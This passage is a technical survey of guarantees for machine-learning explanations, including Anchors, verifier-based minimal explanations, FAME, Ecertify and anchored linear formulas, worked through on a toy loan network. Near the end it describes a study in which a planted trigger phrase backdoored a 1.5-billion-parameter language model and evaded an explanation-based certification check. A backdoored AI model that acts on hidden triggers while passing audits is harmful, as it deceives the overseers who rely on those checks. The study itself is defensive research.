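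For text, the distribution can produce a rule that is wrong about real sentences. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, found that the official program by default replaces each word outside the rule with a placeholder with probability one half. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". If a review contains "good" once and "very" five times, at least one "very" survives in 96.9% of the samples. This is high enough for the rule "any review with 'good' is positive" to pass, although the classifier rejects every review that has "good" without "very". With four occurrences of "very", the figure drops to 93.8%, which is too low, so the rule has to mention both words. Lopardo and colleagues observed this change in the rule when they ran the program.

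Anchors also doesn't guarantee the shortest rule. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) sought the shortest sufficiently precise rule in *Nothing Else Matters*, which describes a forerunner of the method, but they considered an exact search infeasible. Twenty possible conditions already give about a million combinations. The 2018 program guarantees only that its choice at each step is probably almost as precise as the best available. A step-by-step search can discard two conditions that do little separately but would work well together.

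Near a decision boundary, even a good rule may be too specific to be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man whom a model places in the higher income group with a probability of only 0.57. The rule explaining this prediction has nine conditions, including his age range, race, occupation and country, so it applies to almost nobody else.

Still, a rule has an advantage over a list of weights, because its reader can tell when it applies. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict a model's decisions and to answer "I don't know" when unsure. After one explanation per task, those who saw a rule were right in 93% to 100% of the predictions they made, compared with 58% to 98% for those who saw LIME's weights. The rule group also answered fewer of the questions, 25% to 43%, compared with 54% to 89% for the LIME group.

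### Proving that a set of features is enough

A sufficient explanation is a set of features whose current values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. Unlike the rules above, which restrict features to ranges, it holds them at exact values.

One way to find a minimal sufficient explanation is to use a verifier, a program that takes a network and a set of inputs and either finds an input with a different decision or proves that there is none. The search starts with every feature fixed, which is trivially sufficient. It then goes through the features one by one, freeing each and running the verifier. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the feature is fixed again. Otherwise it stays free.

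For the applicant at (0.8, 0.8), we first let income vary and keep savings at 0.8. The verifier finds (0.2, 0.8), which scores −0.5, so income has to stay fixed. We then let savings vary and find (0.8, 0.5), which scores −0.2. Both features are needed, so the explanation is the entire application. Fixing only savings at 0.8 would preserve the approval for 55% of possible incomes, and fixing only income at 0.8 would preserve it for 43% of possible savings values.

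Such an explanation is true but tells the applicant little. Many researchers therefore let the free features move only a limited distance from their present values. The limit has a large effect on the answer, even for this small network:

| Largest change to a free feature | Minimal sufficient explanations |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | None of the features needs fixing |
| 0.2 | Income alone, or savings alone |
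| 0.3 | Savings alone |
| 0.4 | Income and savings together |

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in a classifier of MNIST handwritten digits. Raising the limit from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average explanation from 59 of the 784 pixels to 219. A short explanation may therefore mean only that the proof covers a small neighbourhood.

### Verifying a smaller network first

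For a picture with 784 pixels, this search requires 784 verifier queries, each of which may be hard to solve. Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation by running most of these queries on a smaller network. They build this network by merging hidden units that behave similarly and replacing their exact outputs with a range guaranteed to contain them. A set of features that is sufficient for every value in the range is also sufficient for the original network.

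Suppose we do this to our network by replacing h2 with its range, and let features change by up to 0.3. With savings fixed at 0.8, income can vary from 0.5 to 1, so h1 is at least 0.3 and h2 is between 0 and 0.2. The score is therefore at least 2 × 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1, which doesn't prove approval. The apparent counterexample has an income of 0.5 and h2 = 0.2. But in the real network, h2 is 0 at that income and the score is 0.1, so the counterexample is false. When we restore h2, the proof succeeds. Bassan and colleagues automate these steps, starting with 10% of the units and restoring another 10% whenever a counterexample turns out to be false.

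They tested the method on three image classifiers. The one for MNIST had seven hidden layers of 200 units each. The others classified objects (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), and each had two convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. These are the average times for one complete explanation, and the average explanation sizes when the researchers stopped both methods early, after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds respectively:

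| Classifier | Time, full network only | Time, smaller networks first | Pixels kept at time limit, full network only | Pixels kept at time limit, smaller networks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 409 of 784 | 204 of 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 of 1,024 | 308 of 1,024 |
| GTSRB | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 of 1,024 | 231 of 1,024 |

The faster method still needs almost three hours for one traffic sign. The proofs also cover only changes of at most 0.01 per pixel for MNIST and GTSRB and 0.001 for CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit picture are about 0.004 apart, so the CIFAR-10 proofs would cover no 8-bit picture except the original.

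Bassan and colleagues also used these small neighbourhoods to check Anchors' explanations. Anchors took about a second or less per picture, but its explanations were provably sufficient for only 25% of the MNIST pictures, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. The pixels it chose were therefore usually not enough to guarantee the prediction in these neighbourhoods. This doesn't break Anchors' own guarantee, which permits exceptions and uses a different distribution.

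In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) cite an earlier finding that one explanation can fit both an approved and a declined loan application. Our rule with the threshold of 0.5 does this for (0.8, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.7). Izza and colleagues argue that such explanations offer no insight into the refusal and that nobody should use model-agnostic methods in high-risk settings. That seems too strong for an auditor who wants an overview of the bank's policy and knows that the rule fails for one applicant in 120. The objection is fair when the bank gives the rule to an individual, who may be the exception.

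### FAME and the limits of minimality

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) tries to free many features at once. Checking each feature separately and then freeing all the harmless ones would be a mistake, because features that are safe to vary alone may not be safe to vary together. In our example with a limit of 0.2, either income or savings can vary safely while the other is fixed, but if both vary, the applicant may end up at (0.6, 0.6), where the score is −0.1.

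FAME avoids this by adding up how much the features could lower the score margin together. It replaces the network with a linear formula that never exceeds the true margin in the permitted region. For our network and a limit of 0.2, one such formula is 1.5·x1 + 2.5·x2 − 2.7, which equals 0.5 for the applicant. A fall of 0.2 in income would reduce this value by 0.3, and the same fall in savings would reduce it by 0.5. FAME can therefore free income, but not both features, because their combined reduction of 0.8 is more than 0.5. With more features, it frees those with the smallest reductions first, for as long as the total stays within the formula's value. It then recalculates the formula for the smaller set of features still in question, which tightens the bound and often allows it to free more.

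The resulting explanation is always sufficient, but it is minimal only relative to the approximate bounds. A feature may stay in the explanation because the bounds were too loose to show that it could be removed. To get a truly minimal explanation, Boumazouza and colleagues pass FAME's answer to VeriX+, an earlier program that uses an exact verifier. They compared this combination with VeriX+ alone on networks much smaller than most of those above. The fully connected ones had two hidden layers of ten units.

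| Network | Features kept, VeriX+ alone | Time | Features kept, FAME then VeriX+ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 s | 224 | 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 s | 114 | 33.8 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 s | 333 | 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 s | 322 | 138.1 s |

The paper claims that its explanations are consistently smaller and faster to compute, but on the fully connected GTSRB network they became larger. Skipping the exact step saves much more time. On the convolutional GTSRB network, FAME alone took 7.4 seconds and kept as many features on average as the full combination.

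Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a deeper network for CIFAR-10, a ResNet with two residual blocks, five convolutional layers and two linear layers. They allowed each pixel to change by 2/255. Exact methods ran out of time or memory, so nobody knows how large the minimal explanations are. One pass of FAME freed an average of only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated passes freed 476, leaving 548 in the explanation, and took about 32 minutes on a powerful graphics processor. The full procedure adds a final check of single pixels to look for more to free, which should not lower the number, yet the paper reports only 241 freed pixels and doesn't explain the drop. Either way, the explanation keeps more than half of the picture, and an unknown share of those pixels may not be needed.

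### Accepting a few exceptions

Explanations that keep half of an image are hard to read, so some researchers no longer require an explanation to always preserve the decision, but still calculate exactly how often it does. Izza and colleagues study sets of features that, when fixed, keep the decision the same with a probability above a chosen threshold. For the applicant at (0.8, 0.8), savings alone would pass a threshold of 50%, because fixing them preserves the approval for 55% of incomes. Income alone would fail, and a threshold of 60% would require both features. Anchors estimates such probabilities from samples, whereas Izza and colleagues aim to compute them exactly, which removes sampling uncertainty.

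Checking a probabilistic explanation is harder than proving that an ordinary sufficient explanation has no exceptions, because a computer has to determine what share of all inputs are counterexamples instead of looking for just one. For classifiers written as logical circuits, deciding whether a small enough set of features exists is complete for NP^PP, a complexity class that here combines a search over sets with a counting problem for each. Izza and colleagues consider such problems almost certainly out of reach of current automated reasoners.

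Fixing another feature can never make a sufficient explanation insufficient, but it can lower the probability that the prediction stays the same. For example, the bank approves an applicant with income 0.3 and savings 0.98, whose score is 0.06. If neither feature is fixed, the bank approves 23% of evenly spread applicants. Fixing income at 0.3 lowers this to 5%, because only applicants with savings above 0.95 are then approved. Removing features one at a time may therefore stop at a set where removing any single feature lowers the probability too far, even though removing several together would not.

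Such rules are easier to guarantee for some simpler models. In a decision tree, a program can add up the probabilities of the paths that lead to each decision, and Izza and colleagues show that it can find, in polynomial time, a set of features from which no single one can be removed without breaking the guarantee. In their experiments, usually no group of features could be removed either. They obtain similar results for naive Bayes classifiers and some graph-based models, but these don't extend to neural networks.

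### Inputs that cannot occur

A proof over all inputs also covers unrealistic ones. If nobody with savings of 0.8 has an income below 0.45, it seems unreasonable to add income to the explanation just because the network would refuse such a person. Limiting how far inputs can differ from the original applicant helps somewhat, but it also excludes realistic applicants who differ more.

In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, Cooper and Amgoud (2024) analyse a more direct remedy, which is to specify which inputs are impossible and exclude them from the proof. Suppose the bank knows that no applicant's income is more than 0.3 below their savings. Anyone with savings of 0.8 then has an income of at least 0.5, so savings alone are a sufficient explanation for our applicant, with no other limit on how far income can move. More generally, Cooper and Amgoud prove that every minimal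 explanation found without constraints contains one that is minimal with them, so excluding impossible inputs can shorten an explanation but never makes a longer one necessary.

Constraints can also produce explanations that include irrelevant features. Suppose a bank's model refuses everyone with a low income and uses no other feature, and suppose everyone with a high income has a savings account. For an applicant with a low income and no savings account, "she has no savings account" is a sufficient explanation of the refusal, because anyone without an account must have a low income. But the model doesn't use savings accounts, so opening one would not help her. Cooper and Amgoud call such an explanation superfluous.

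A decision can also have a very large number of minimal explanations. In another of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, the model again uses only one feature, but that feature is present exactly when enough of the others are. If at least 10 of 20 other features have to be present, an input with all of them has 184,756 minimal explanations that don't mention the feature the model uses, and one that does. Cooper and Amgoud propose discarding an explanation if another covers all the same possible inputs and more, which in this example leaves only the correct one. Finding explanations that meet this condition is much harder, however. Working from a sample of possible inputs makes it easier, but the explanations for different decisions may then not be coherent with one another.

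This assumes that someone can write down the constraints. That is feasible for loan applications, where a rule about income and savings can be checked against records. It is much harder for photographs, because nobody has a formula that separates possible pictures from impossible ones. A false constraint also undermines the proof, because an applicant it rules out may still apply.

### One decision, several minimal explanations

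Minimal explanations are often not unique. With a limit of 0.2, both "income is 0.8" and "savings are 0.8" are minimal sufficient explanations for our applicant. If the search frees income first, it returns savings, and if it frees savings first, it returns income. Asking for the smallest explanation wouldn't decide between them, because each contains one feature.

The order also affects the size of explanations in practice. When Bassan and colleagues freed pixels in MNIST images starting with those the network was least sensitive to, the explanations averaged 153 pixels. The average was 176 with an order based on Shapley values, which underlie SHAP, and 231 with the pixels' usual order. FAME doesn't need an order for its main step, but its rule of first freeing the features with the smallest effect also determines which of several possible explanations it returns.

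A verifier-based explainer still returns the same explanation each time if the feature order is fixed and every query runs to completion. Bassan and colleagues prove that using smaller networks to speed up the search doesn't change the explanation. A time limit can change it, because a faster computer may free more features before the search stops.

Anchors is less repeatable. Lopardo and colleagues showed that for an idealised version that examines every possible rule, sampling errors don't change the choice if one rule is clearly ahead. By their bound, it takes about 56,000 samples per rule to keep all the estimates for a 20-word review within 0.0125 of the truth with 95% confidence. When the classifier is very confident, many equally short rules pass the test, and the real program chooses among them more or less at random. For a simple classifier of Yelp reviews, the theory predicts which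 words a rule should contain. The average Jaccard index between those words and the actual rules was 0.80 for the least confident positive predictions, but only 0.35 across all positive predictions.

A bank can exploit the choice of order, as it can the choice of LIME's random seed. To avoid mentioning a feature, it could free that feature first, and would often get a correct explanation without it. An explanation that leaves out sex, for example, shows only that sex could not change this decision while the listed features kept their values, not that the network ignores sex.

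An auditor can get an answer that doesn't depend on the order by asking which features belong to every sufficient explanation. For each feature, she lets only that feature vary and looks for a counterexample. If one exists, every sufficient explanation must include that feature. For our applicant, this test identifies only savings when the limit is 0.3 and both features when it is 0.4. When the limit is 0.2, it identifies neither, because either feature can replace the other.

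## What does a probabilistic fidelity certificate promise?

For the applicant at (0.8, 0.6), the formula x1 + 3·x2 − 2.5 equals the loan network's score throughout a square of half-width 0.1. Someone who needs only an approximate score could use it over a larger area. Where x2 exceeds x1, the network's score is 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2.5 instead, so the formula is off by x2 − x1. If the bank tolerates errors of up to 0.1, it can use the formula throughout a square of half-width up to 0.15. In a larger square, savings exceed income by more than 0.1 at the upper left corner.

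We can calculate this limit because we know the network's formulas. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) describes Ecertify, a program that estimates the limit from queries alone. The user supplies an input, an explanation of it and a fidelity threshold. Ecertify looks for the largest cube around the input in which the explanation meets the threshold everywhere. Fidelity at a point is 1 minus the size of the error, so a tolerance of 0.1 corresponds to a threshold of 0.9. The explanation can come from any explainer, as long as we can apply the explanation to other inputs and compare the result with the model's output.

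### Doubling and halving the cube

Ecertify samples points in a cube and passes the cube if they all meet the threshold. It doubles the width after each pass until a cube fails, then tries the width halfway between the last one that passed and the last one that failed. It only queries the shell between the last cube that passed and the new one, since it has already checked the inner cube.

A cube that meets the threshold always passes, because it contains no point that violates it. The only possible mistake is to pass a cube whose violations the sample missed.

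At half-width 0.2, the points with errors above 0.1 form a triangle in one corner, which takes up 3.125% of the square. The probability that 100 uniform queries all miss it is 0.96875¹⁰⁰, or 4.2%. If Ecertify has already passed half-width 0.1, it puts all 100 queries in the shell, where the triangle's share is 4.17%, and the probability of missing it falls to 1.4%. Here is how the search would continue if it made no mistakes:

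| Half-width tried | Largest error in the square | Share of the shell that violates | Chance that 100 queries miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | passes correctly |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.17% | 1.4% |
| 0.15 | 0.1 | 0 | passes correctly |
| 0.175 | 0.15 | 3.85% | 2.0% |
| 0.1625 | 0.125 | 2.00% | 13% |
| 0.15625 | 0.1125 | 1.02% | 36% |
| 0.153125 | 0.10625 | 0.52% | 60% |

The probability of at least one mistake in these seven steps is 78%, so the search will usually return a half-width above 0.15. The excess will be small because large violations are easy to find. An auditor should take the result to mean that errors are probably at most a little over 0.1.

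Dhurandhar and colleagues offer three ways of choosing the points. The uniform strategy picks them uniformly at random. The incremental strategy works in rounds, so with 1,000 queries it makes about 100 per round, first 50 around each of two random centres, then 25 around each of four, and so on. The adaptive strategy also uses centres, but within each round it repeatedly discards the half of the centres whose surroundings look safest and queries more around the rest. This helps if fidelity declines gradually towards the violation, as it does towards the corner of our square, but much less if the violation is an isolated region.

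### A bound that depends on an unknown

For the uniform strategy, Dhurandhar and colleagues prove that the lowest fidelity in the sample is within ε of the true minimum with probability at least

1 − exp(−Q·F)

Q is the number of queries, and F is the share of the region made up of near-worst points, where fidelity is within ε of its minimum. One query misses these points with probability 1 − F, so Q independent queries all miss them with probability (1 − F)^Q, which is at most exp(−Q·F). In our square of half-width 0.2, the largest error is 0.2. With ε = 0.1, F is 3.125%, so 100 queries find at least one near-worst point with probability at least 95.6%. The other two strategies have similar bounds, in which F is the share of near-worst points in the cloud around the best centre.

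In practice the auditor doesn't know F, because calculating it requires knowing the minimum. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest estimating the distribution of fidelity from the sample and using either the lowest sampled fidelity or the threshold in place of the true minimum. They describe the threshold as the conservative choice, but it is conservative only if the cube meets the threshold, which is what the auditor is trying to establish.

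Suppose our 100 queries miss the triangle, so the square of half-width 0.2 passes. If we set ε = 0.05 and use the threshold in place of the minimum, F becomes the share of points with errors above 0.05. About 4 of the 100 sampled points would have such errors, which gives a bound of about 98%. But the largest error is 0.2, so the near-worst points are those with errors above 0.15. They make up only 0.78% of the square, so the correct bound is 54%, and the auditor gets no warning that the queries may have missed the worst errors.

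Another of their bounds does not use F. It compares the lowest sampled fidelity with the second lowest. If the two are close, the true minimum is probably not much lower. The bound holds only in the limit of many queries, and it weakens quickly as features are added. With a gap of 0.001 and ε = 0.05, it gives 98% confidence for two features, 37% for 100 and almost none for 1,000.

The sample does support a weaker claim without any knowledge of F. If 100 uniform queries find no violation, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that at most about 3% of the square violates the tolerance. The same reasoning applies to a rule that 59 random applicants in a row satisfy. Unlike "no violation anywhere", this claim doesn't guarantee that the tolerance holds for the applicant in the corner.

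A guarantee can be certain, rather than probabilistic, if the auditor knows the maximum rate at which the model's score can change, which black-box access alone doesn't reveal. The loan network's score changes by at most 3.16 per unit of distance, and so does the formula. The two are equal at the applicant, so they can't differ by more than 0.1 within a distance of 0.1 / (3.16 + 3.16) = 0.016. This certifies a square of half-width 0.011 without any queries, though the true limit is 13 times larger. Ecertify can use such a square as its starting point.

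### Corners that queries cannot find

In high dimensions, a corner that matters can take up so little of the cube that random queries rarely reach it. Suppose an explanation fails only where every feature is in the upper half of its range. With two features, that corner is a quarter of the cube. With 20, it is about one millionth, and 10,000 uniform queries would all miss it about 99% of the time. The auditor could then correctly claim with 95% confidence that at most 0.03% of the cube violates the tolerance, even though the explanation could be badly wrong for an applicant with high values for every feature.

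Dhurandhar and colleagues tested Ecertify on an artificial model for which they knew the right answer. Near the origin, the model adds up its features, and the explanation is 0.75 times this sum. With a tolerance of 0.25, the true half-width is 1 divided by the number of features. They compared the three strategies with ZO+, a general-purpose optimisation toolbox that they adapted to search for violations. These are average half-widths and times over ten runs, with ten cubes per run and up to 10,000 queries per cube:

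| Features | True half-width | Uniform | Incremental | Adaptive | ZO+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 (0.4 s) | 0.117 (0.6 s) | 0.1 (0.6 s) | 0.1 (15 s) |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 (0.6 s) | 0.01 (1.7 s) | 0.01 (0.5 s) | 0.009 (56 s) |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 (0.6 s) | 0.001 (14 s) | 0.0009 (5 s) | 0.001 (289 s) |

With only ten queries per cube and 1,000 features, ZO+ returned 0.037, 37 times the true width, while the uniform strategy returned half the true width.

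It is hard to see how uniform queries could have produced results this good. Suppose a cube over 1,000 features has a half-width of 0.01, which is ten times too wide. The error in its worst corner is 2.5, ten times the tolerance. At a random point, though, positive and negative values nearly cancel, so the error is typically about 0.05. The probability that 10,000 uniform queries would find even one violation is below one in a thousand, so the search should have accepted this cube.

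The accuracy must therefore depend heavily on how the search chose its widths. Dhurandhar and colleagues discuss one rule that shrinks the next cube to the violating point's closest coordinate. For a random point in a cube of half-width 1 with 1,000 dimensions, that coordinate is about 0.001, which is also the right answer here. If the experiments used a similar rule, the agreement would be a coincidence of the test problem and wouldn't carry over to other models.

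### Trust regions for real models

Dhurandhar and colleagues also certified LIME and SHAP explanations of image classifiers and of tree-based models for two tabular datasets, one with 195 features from heart recordings and the other, HELOC, with 23 features from credit applications. Nobody knows the true half-widths for these models, so the only check is whether the methods agree. They roughly agreed in most cases, and Ecertify was much faster than ZO+. However, agreement doesn't prove that the half-widths are correct, because methods that all sample the same cube can all miss the same corner.

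LIME's regions were typically much larger than SHAP's. For one credit applicant, LIME's formula had a fidelity of 0.87 at the applicant's own input and stayed above the threshold of 0.75 over a wide area. SHAP usually has a fidelity of 1 at the input it explains, but its fidelity falls faster with distance. For another applicant, LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 at the input itself, so LIME had no region, whereas SHAP had one. A larger region doesn't mean a more accurate explanation, and the ranking of the two methods depends on the threshold.

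The researchers suggest reusing a certified explanation for other applicants in its region. On the credit data, this saved about 80% of the queries that LIME would have needed. But they counted an applicant as covered if the top 60% of her features, as ranked by LIME, were inside the cube, even if the rest were not. The certificate doesn't apply to applicants outside the certified region, although in a direct check the reused explanations met the threshold for most applicants.

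Fidelity throughout a region also doesn't imply consistency. For 22 certified credit applicants, LIME's explanations of other applicants in the same region shared an average of 85% of their top five features with the certified explanation, modestly more than the 77% for applicants outside the region.

The half-width can change from run to run because Ecertify uses random samples. Dhurandhar and colleagues recommend averaging over several runs or making more queries. A cautious auditor could instead use the smallest half-width, since a missed violation can only make the cube too large.

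### Guarantees about the average explanation

A bank may also want to know how good its explanations are across all applicants. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020) study this in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* for explainers that fit all their formulas to one fixed set of cases. One such explainer is MAPLE, which weights each case by how often the trees of a random forest group it with the applicant. These explainers can overfit, meaning that their formulas match the network on the fixed set but not on new cases.

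Li and colleagues measure error at realistic applicants. For each applicant, they take the explanation of a nearby point, apply it to the applicant and square the difference between the result and the network's score. They call the average over applicants and nearby points mirrored neighbourhood fidelity, although lower values are better. The more common measure tests an applicant's own explanation at random points around her, many of which may be impossible applicants.

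They prove that, with high probability over the choice of the m stored cases,

average error on new cases ≤ average error on stored cases + Õ(ρ·R)

R is the Rademacher complexity of the permitted formulas, which measures how well they can fit random noise. For simple formulas it shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. The factor ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap, from 1 if they all coincide to √m if none overlap. Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors, so the bound shows a trend, but a bank can't calculate a specific number from it.

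With 10,000 stored cases, in a simple setting that Li and colleagues analyse, neighbourhoods that each hold 1% of the population give ρ = 10. The last term is 10/100 = 0.1, apart from the hidden factors. If each neighbourhood holds only 0.01% of the population, ρ is 100 and the term is 1. Collecting more cases would not reduce the term if the neighbourhoods shrank in proportion. Wide neighbourhoods make it easier to guarantee that explanations carry over to new applicants, but a simple formula fits a wide neighbourhood less well. In experiments on standard regression datasets, the gap between stored and new cases narrowed as the neighbourhoods widened.

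You can infer little about the error in one person's explanation from an average. An average squared error of 0.01 could mean that every explanation is off by 0.1, or that 99% are perfect and 1% are off by a full point. The average only limits how common large errors are. With an average of 0.01, at most 4% of explanations can be off by 0.5 or more.

### Formulas that match the prediction they explain

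A fitted surrogate can give the wrong score even for the input it is supposed to explain, as LIME's formula does for our applicant in the square of half-width 0.2. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) propose probabilistic linear explanations, which must match the model's prediction exactly at the explained input, a condition they call anchoring. They also allow at most k non-zero weights to keep the formula readable.

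All features are yes-or-no statements. In one example, a model charges a customer 8% interest, and the explanation has two terms. Her low debt lowers the rate by 3 percentage points, and her short credit history raises it by 11. A rule that only listed the two features couldn't show that one lowers the rate and the other raises it.

To test such a formula, one generates random neighbours of the customer. Each feature keeps her value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), so a larger σ makes the neighbours more similar to her. This probability is 50% at σ = 0, 73% at σ = 1 and 95% at σ = 3. The fidelity error is the average squared difference between the formula and the model over all neighbours, divided by 4. The relevance error is how far the model's predictions differ from its prediction for the customer, among only the neighbours to whom the formula gives the same value as to her. For a yes-or-no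 decision, it is the probability that such a neighbour gets a different decision from hers.

With fitted weights, changes to two features rarely cancel exactly, so these matching neighbours are usually those who share all k features with the customer. The relevance error of a decision is then the fraction of these neighbours who get a different decision, or 1 minus what Anchors calls the precision of a rule that fixes those k features.

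Koriche and colleagues prove that, for an anchored formula,

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error

Among the matching neighbours, the formula's value equals the customer's prediction, so relevance errors and fidelity errors are the same for them. The relevance error is therefore these neighbours' contribution to the fidelity error, divided by the probability that a neighbour matches. This probability is at least the chance that all k features keep their values, which is 1/(1 + e^(−σ))^k.

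For k = 5, the factor is 32 at σ = 0, 4.8 at σ = 1, 1.9 at σ = 2 and about 1.27 at σ = 3. A fidelity error of 0.1 would give a bound of 3.2 on the relevance error at σ = 0, which guarantees nothing because the error cannot exceed 1. At σ = 3, the bound would be about 0.13. The guarantee is strongest for neighbours who hardly differ from the customer. A low relevance error does not guarantee a low fidelity error, since the formula can still fit badly elsewhere.

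Finding the formula with the lowest relevance error is NP^PP-hard for ReLU networks, as is finding the smallest probabilistic explanations in the previous section. Koriche and colleagues therefore minimise the fidelity error on a sample. They use either mixed integer programming, which finds the best formula for the sample but can be slow, or a faster method called iterative hard thresholding, which repeatedly improves the weights and then moves to the nearest anchored formula with at most k weights.

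They compared both methods with LIME and MAPLE on 16 datasets with 12 to 1,652 yes-or-no features. The models were neural networks, and each explainer explained ten inputs per dataset, with k = 5, σ = 1 and 5,000 sampled neighbours. LIME always used five features, but its formula's output differed from the model's prediction in all 160 cases. In 7 of the 80 classification cases, the difference was over 1, more than half the distance between the two class values, −1 and +1. MAPLE's output differed from the prediction in 84% of cases, and it used an average of 598 features on the largest dataset.

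LIME sometimes had the lower fidelity error, for example 0.094 against 0.104 on criminal-justice data. Koriche and colleagues show that this advantage grows with LIME's gap at the explained input, so LIME gains it by solving an easier problem. Their own methods consistently had lower relevance errors than LIME. Anchoring can't be the direct cause, because shifting the constant in LIME's formula would anchor it without changing the set of matching neighbours or the relevance error. LIME probably does worse because it chooses less informative features.

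The fast method took at most 0.14 seconds per explanation, and its fidelity error matched the exact method's to three decimal places on 12 datasets. Within its two-minute limit, the exact method proved its answer optimal in every case with up to 69 features, but in only 2 of the 60 cases with 149 or more.

The formal guarantees are much weaker than these results. On credit approvals, the fidelity error of 0.107 limits the relevance error only to 0.51, so up to about half of the matching applicants could get a different decision. That limit also ignores sampling error. For k = 5 and 100 features, the theorem requires about 2.9 million samples to keep sampling error within 0.1 with 95% confidence, and with 5,000 samples it doesn't apply to any of the 16 datasets. For the fast method, the theorem also multiplies the best achievable fidelity error by 516 at σ = 1. Koriche and colleagues acknowledge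 that this factor is far larger than the gap they observed.

An auditor can get a better guarantee by checking the finished explanation on fresh neighbours. At σ = 1 and k = 5, at least 21% of random neighbours match, so about 280 draws should produce 59 matches. If all 59 get the same decision as the customer, the auditor can claim with 95% confidence that the relevance error is below 5%.

### Certifying explanations separately from predictions

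Many safeguards for deployed models concern predictions. Conformal prediction, for example, measures how badly a model fits each of a set of held-out labelled cases, then uses these measurements to build sets of answers that contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, argue that no check of this kind can establish that a model decides for good reasons.

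Their main theorem uses a feature that never varies in the test data. Suppose the bank adds 2·x3 to the loan network's score, where x3 is a new input that is 1 for people who apply through a new mobile app and 0 for everyone else. The app hasn't launched yet, so the old and new networks have the same accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage on every past application. Once the app launches, the new network approves everyone who applies through it. Reading the weights would expose the problem before the launch. In an artificial test with 12 features, two such models made identical predictions on the test data, but their accuracy in use was 82% and 41%.

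The theorem by Shakhovska and colleagues covers only auditors who see predictions for cases drawn from the test data. It therefore doesn't support their broader conclusion that auditors can't certify a model against this failure before deployment if a vendor hides its weights and gradients. An auditor who can choose queries would reveal the change in our network with one query where x3 = 1. A trigger that required an unusual combination of many features would be much harder to find, for the same reason that a corner of a high-dimensional cube is hard to find.

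They propose to grant a certificate only where both the predictions and the explanations pass. Their explanation check mostly uses a profile of how strongly the model relies on each feature overall. Drift is 1 minus the cosine similarity between this profile and a reference profile from an earlier period, and the explanation passes if drift is at most 0.20. They call the opposite of drift "fidelity", but it measures agreement with the earlier profile rather than agreement between an explanation and the model. If the loan network's weights changed from (1, 3) to (3, 1), the drift would be 0.4 and the explanation would fail, even if it described the new weights perfectly. If the weights doubled to (2, 6), the drift would be zero although the scores had changed. A model that relied on the wrong features in the reference period would also pass this check if it kept relying on them.

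Shakhovska and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict which Telegram messages people would forward widely. With 300 training messages instead of 4,000, the drift rose from 0.13 to 0.33, while conformal coverage was still 91%. The explanations were exact in both cases, because the feature contributions added up to the model's output, but the model trained on 300 messages did not closely resemble the reference model.

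The researchers also planted a rare cue in the training messages, so that adding it to any message would make the model predict wide forwarding. The attack's success rate rose to 88%, while accuracy on similarly altered validation data improved and coverage stayed at 90%. The only useful warning sign was the drift, which rose from 0.10 to 0.18. That was still below the limit of 0.20, so the compromised model would have passed the explanation check.

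Shakhovska and colleagues' explanation check missed the attack on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. A planted phrase eventually changed the prediction in every attacked message, but they computed the explanations on clean texts, which never contained the phrase. An explanation of how a model treats ordinary inputs need not show how it treats a trigger. They report the miss as a limit of their method.

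The proposal also includes certificates for the quality of individual explanations. To issue a conformal certificate, the bank would measure the explanation's error for 99 past applicants and sort the results. If the 95th smallest is 0.08, the error for a new applicant is at most 0.08 with a probability of at least 95%. This requires no assumptions about the network, but the new applicant must come from the same population as the 99. The probability is an average over applicants, so errors for an unusual group could exceed 0.08 much more often. The guarantee no longer holds when the population changes over time, so Shakhovska and colleagues treat their later coverage figures as measurements.

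For deep networks, they suggest randomised smoothing, which averages the explanation over random noise around the input. The average can't change abruptly, so one can prove a limit on how much it differs between similar applicants. Smoothing therefore certifies consistency, but it makes the explanation somewhat less exact. The neighbouring applicants at (0.71, 0.70) and (0.70, 0.71) have exact weights of (1, 3) and (2, 2). With normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each feature, their average weights are about (1.44, 2.56) and (1.56, 2.44).

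## Which explanations still hold after the model is updated?

The guarantees for linear formulas, rules and fidelity certificates each cover one fixed network. When the bank updates that network, the proofs no longer apply, although some of their conclusions may still be true.

Suppose the bank gives h1 a weight of 1.8 instead of 2, so that the score becomes f′ = 1.8·h1 − h2 − 0.5. The applicant at (0.8, 0.6) now scores 0.02 instead of 0.1, so she still gets her loan. Here is what happens to some explanations of the old network:

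| Explanation | Old network | Updated network |
|---|---|---|
| Exact formula at (0.8, 0.6) | x1 + 3·x2 − 2.5 | 0.8·x1 + 2.8·x2 − 2.3 |
| "Income of at least 0.6 and savings of at least 0.7 give approval" | always true | always true |
| The same rule with an income of at least 0.5 | 99.17% precision | 97.98% precision |
| Exact list of rules for all decisions | no errors | wrong for 2.0% of evenly spread applicants |
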